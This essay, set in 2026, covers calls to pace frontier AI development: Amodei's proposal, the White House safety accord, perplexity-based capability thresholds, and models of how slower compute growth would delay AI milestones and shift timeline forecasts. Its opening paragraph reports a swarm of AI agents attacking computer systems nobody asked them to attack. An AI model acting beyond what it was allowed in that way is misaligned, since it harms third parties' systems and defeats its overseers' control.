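On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Amodei was not proposing to halt training. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, describes a plan with three steps:

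- Frontier developers give outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees.
- AI companies in democratic countries coordinate.
- Governments and companies coordinate worldwide, possibly with a speed limit on how fast AI improves itself.

Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to slow down and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* says competition authorities might treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as illegal collusion, an obstacle that comes with having so few companies.

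The first formal agreement was much weaker. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

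The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on the speed of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the signatories already did most of what the accord covers. If the government later made the accord law, smaller developers would have to pay for systems that the largest companies already have. Safety rules could therefore increase concentration, though the size of the effect would depend on whether the rules applied only to the most capable models.

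On 30 November OpenAI proposed limiting AI through a series of capability thresholds in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Developers would cross each threshold only after showing that their safeguards were good enough, and could raise the limits as safety methods improved. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

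OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next token a probability p, then

log-perplexity = average of −ln p

A lower number means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. At 0.99, a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. At 0.76, that falls to 2.1 tokens. Pachocki expects major new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

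Perplexity is hard to saturate, and it captures gains from better algorithms, which a limit on training compute would miss. But Pachocki concedes that results from different companies are hard to compare, and OpenAI's figures come from its private code. Perplexity also misses improvements made after pretraining. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI could therefore have developed its reasoning models without reaching a perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's level.

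Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on a shared measure. But he argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. Combining perplexity with tests of finished models would address part of this objection, and OpenAI had already proposed using other evaluations alongside it.

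By 5 December the companies had agreed only to the accord's voluntary controls and audits and to further meetings. They had not set a capability limit or chosen a common way to measure one. Some had slowed down on their own. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. On 30 November Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments and independent testing, which would bind even companies that preferred not to take part.

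## How much slower computing growth would delay AI

Whether developers slow down by agreement or because they run out of chips or money, the practical result is that new abilities arrive later. Forecasters usually estimate how much later from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They guess how much of it an ability needs and how fast the supply is growing. Because growth compounds, the calculation uses logarithms:

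years to wait = log(multiple of today's effective compute) / log(growth per year)

Suppose an ability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the ability arrives in 2.8 years. If the two rates fall to 2.5-fold and twofold, effective compute grows fivefold a year and the ability arrives in 4.3 years, a year and a half later.

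The delay is longer for more distant abilities. One that needs a million times today's effective compute would arrive in 8.6 years instead of 5.6. A later slowdown also causes less delay. If growth stays at 12-fold for two more years before dropping to fivefold, the 1,000-fold ability is only five months late, because developers have made most of the progress they need before the slowdown begins.

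Estimating how much effective compute an ability needs is the hard part of forecasting when AI will reach it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* used several guesses, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and put human-level AI at dates centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of the report's premises held up but that its date was about twenty years too late. Slower growth in effective compute makes the date less certain as well as later, because the same error in the estimate shifts the date further. If a forecaster's threshold is ten times too high, the predicted date is 11 months too late when effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and 17 months too late when it grows fivefold.

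### A model that ties progress to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, avoid guessing a threshold by forecasting METR's time horizon directly. In their model the time horizon depends only on effective compute. Algorithms improve according to the idea-production equation, but the research effort in it is experimental compute, with no separate role for researchers. After a short adjustment, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's research compute, then

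growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Gamma (γ) is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. The estimate is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Between 2019 and 2025 both the time horizon and compute seemed to grow at steady rates, which in the model can happen only if γ is constant. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of compute. These rates are logarithmic, so halving compute growth means going from fourfold a year to twofold. A time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every 14.

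Two steady trends aren't enough to show what happens when one of them changes. Anything else that grew steadily over those years, such as the amount of training data, would fit equally well. The causal claim comes from the model's assumptions, above all that compute is what limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. They also try a version that includes human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI had grown 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

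An experimental check compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences in ability should come mostly from compute. Across 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single value of γ explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark. This rose to 95% after an adjustment for models trained with too little data for their size.

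That is a good fit, but the evidence is thin. It covers only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The gains also levelled off somewhat in the largest models. The same data imply that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval runs from roughly twofold to 37-fold, so the data are weak evidence of how much of the progress came from algorithms.

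The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, as the press reported them in September 2025. Under those projections, the company's compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028, then more slowly. (The argument that larger investments take longer to build predicts a similar slowdown.) In the model, this slowdown delays 50% reliability on tasks that take a person a month from 2029 to 2033. Reliability of 80% on these tasks comes seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer because the 80% time horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth happens after the slowdown.

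If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delays get longer. AI would reach 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

### Testing the model on what followed

By November 2026 the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month pace. For the model to explain this, annual growth in research compute would have had to rise from about 3.5-fold to about 11-fold. But OpenAI's total computing power grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and its planned compute spending only tripled in 2026.

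The acceleration had begun before the paper came out, but fitting one straight line from 2019 to 2025 hid it. Epoch AI found that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

So something other than the amount of compute raised the pace, but slower compute growth could still reduce it. If compute accounts for the old seven-month doubling and the extra speed has an independent cause, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to a little under five. That effect is much smaller than the model predicts, and it would stay that small only while the independent cause lasted.

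### What could explain the faster pace

One possible explanation is a one-off gain from reinforcement learning. When developers first used it to train reasoning models, it took up a small part of their compute, so they could expand it much faster than their total compute. If its share starts at 1% and grows tenfold a year, it reaches 100% in two years, and after that reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, favoured this explanation and predicted that the old seven-month doubling would return in 2026 or 2027. Even then, two years at the faster pace would have made models' time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.

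The slowdown did not come in 2026. In May, METR put the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, about double the best figure from a few weeks earlier. A reader of the essay had thought that growth in the 80% horizon had already slowed to its earlier rate after OpenAI's o3 model, and some METR staff had suspected that measurement noise inflated the latest 50% figures.

Automated research, which the model leaves out, is another possible cause. It fits METR's conclusion that most of the current acceleration at Anthropic comes from using AI, but it fits 2024 badly, because AI systems did little research then. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, July 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's progress had jumped with Mythos Preview and then seemed to return to its old rate for two months, although staff were using the model heavily. A larger training run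 could explain the jump. But METR's later review, which included unreleased models, found that the faster pace had continued.

The acceleration may also be smaller than the tests suggest. Epoch AI warns that AI progress may not have accelerated as much on work whose results are hard to check as in programming and mathematics. Wiblin's examples include a Stockholm café whose bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months while an AI agent ran it, and a benchmark of month-long office projects in which the best model met every requirement only about 3% of the time.

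Wiblin also notes that METR times people who are new to the code they work on, and that someone who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time. This affects the level of the time horizon but not its growth. If every horizon were a tenth as long, each milestone would come about a year later at the current pace, and the growth rate would still have risen in 2024.

The explanations lead to different expectations for 2027.

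| Explanation | Expected in 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain from reinforcement learning | The time horizon's doubling time returns to about seven months | Another year of doubling every three or four months |
| Automated research | Doubling stays under four months or gets faster, even if compute growth slows | Slower progress despite much heavier use of AI in research |
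| Tests that favour checkable work | Test scores keep rising quickly while other work improves more slowly | Equally fast gains in work such as running a business |

Several of these could be true at once, and one new model's score won't be enough to tell which are. Epoch AI's trend line for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reaches 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for a new record-holder. If progress slowed from 14 points a year to seven, the score after a year would be seven points lower, which is less than the 10-point width of that interval.

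### Whether automated research outweighs slower compute

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the trends will hold, with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and the largest models of 2030 using about 1,000 times as much as the leading models when the report was written. At that time, a large training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. At Epoch AI's growth rates, training runs could grow faster than that total for about five and a half years before one needed all of it.

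Epoch AI says heavy automation of research might cause progress to depart from the trend. It meant its forecast of AI abilities as a minimum, and parts of that forecast now look very cautious. For example, it listed proving a substantial new theorem without human help among the tasks at which AI had improved little with scale.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on the automation of AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's estimates for Anthropic to conclude that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of rapidly automated research. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. The term means AI that a company would rather depend on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

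*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much automation could weaken the effect of compute on AI progress. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. During that period, a given amount of compute becomes ten times as productive for research because better models do better research. Research compute also doubles every six months, and the pace of progress rises with its square root. The transition takes 18 months if half of all compute goes to research, and cutting that share to a quarter lengthens it to only 22.1 months.

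Under the same equations, Gan's transition would take about 22.5 months if compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six. Under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, the same slowdown would double the time from 18 months to 36. If compute stopped growing, Gan's transition would still finish in about 32 months, but the proportional rule allows no lasting growth.

These forecasts differ in whether they assume research speeds up when AI systems improve but compute doesn't. Gan assumes it does and takes the 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project, so Gan's model isn't independent evidence. Its numbers are illustrative, and it begins only once AI can already automate a large part of research. Before that point, slower compute growth could delay the start of the transition by much more than it lengthens the transition itself.

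The version of the proportional model with human researchers can be used to estimate roughly how much AI labour would cancel a slowdown. If compute growth fell from fourfold a year to twofold, effective research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep the time horizon growing at the same rate. Anthropic's staff estimates rose from fourfold in the spring to 12-fold in the autumn. Taken literally, that is ninefold growth a year, which is more than enough, but METR gave those estimates little weight. The formula also puts no cap on what labour can achieve with limited compute, and whether there is such a cap is the point in dispute.

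### How forecasters' dates changed in 2026

Most forecasters who updated in 2026 moved their dates earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Kokotajlo still gave a superhuman AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Wiblin moved his dates for fully automated AI research about a year earlier, mainly because of useful agents, fast-growing revenue and reports of faster research at Anthropic.

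Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts and Todd also predicted slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main exception and were slightly too optimistic.

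A broader panel gives much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

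The panel's short-term forecasts soon looked slow. The experts answered between 20 April and 11 May. When the survey opened, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's figure for Mythos Preview nearly reached that before the survey closed. The same experts gave an even chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. That is only 1.2 doublings from 3.4 hours, so the two medians imply a doubling time of about three years after 2026.

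Such a forecast requires a severe slowdown, but the panel's reasons for expecting one are unclear. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the results leaves out the answers. In its earlier survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, respondents with similar forecasts gave very different reasons. Some saw the data-centre boom as a bubble, while others expected better agents to bring in far more revenue. A late median date is therefore weak evidence that experts expect any particular shortage.

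Forecasters who explain their reasoning often cite shortages to justify leaving some chance of much later dates. A reply on the AI Futures Project's site attributes part of that chance to compute and human labour both growing more slowly in later years. Wiblin expects AI to be using a huge share of the world's chips and memory by 2030, after which training compute can't grow as quickly. On this view, if AI hasn't automated its own research by about 2030, it could take much longer to do so. But most of Wiblin's reasons for allowing later dates concern AI's abilities, such as whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to messier ones.

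### How limits combine

A limit on one input causes a longer delay when another input has also slowed. In the example at the start, effective compute grew 12-fold a year because compute grew fourfold and algorithms improved threefold. If only compute growth slows, to 2.5-fold a year, the ability that needs 1,000 times more effective compute arrives about 0.65 years late. If only algorithmic progress slows, to twofold a year, it arrives about 0.54 years late. If both slow, the delay is 1.5 years, which is more than the 1.2-year sum of the separate delays.

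The two slowdowns are also likely to happen together, because less compute means fewer experiments and smaller gains from algorithms that help more at larger scale. If weaker models then bring in less revenue, investors may fund less compute in the next round. But scarce chips also give engineers a stronger reason to use compute efficiently, as Chinese developers have done under export controls.

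Limits at different stages of the same supply chain don't multiply, because the scarcest part sets the output. If an industry has enough packaging for 100,000 chips a month, enough memory for 110,000 and enough processor dies for 130,000, doubling the packaging raises output by only 10%, because memory then runs short. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory limited real chip production in 2025. The limit shifted in 2026, when dies ran short. New packaging plants will therefore restore the old growth rate only if the other stages can keep up.

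The same problem arises inside AI companies. Automating research removes the shortage of staff, but the shortage of chips for experiments then limits progress. A company that learns to run those experiments with much less compute may still have to wait for long tasks to finish, or for people to judge work that no program can check.
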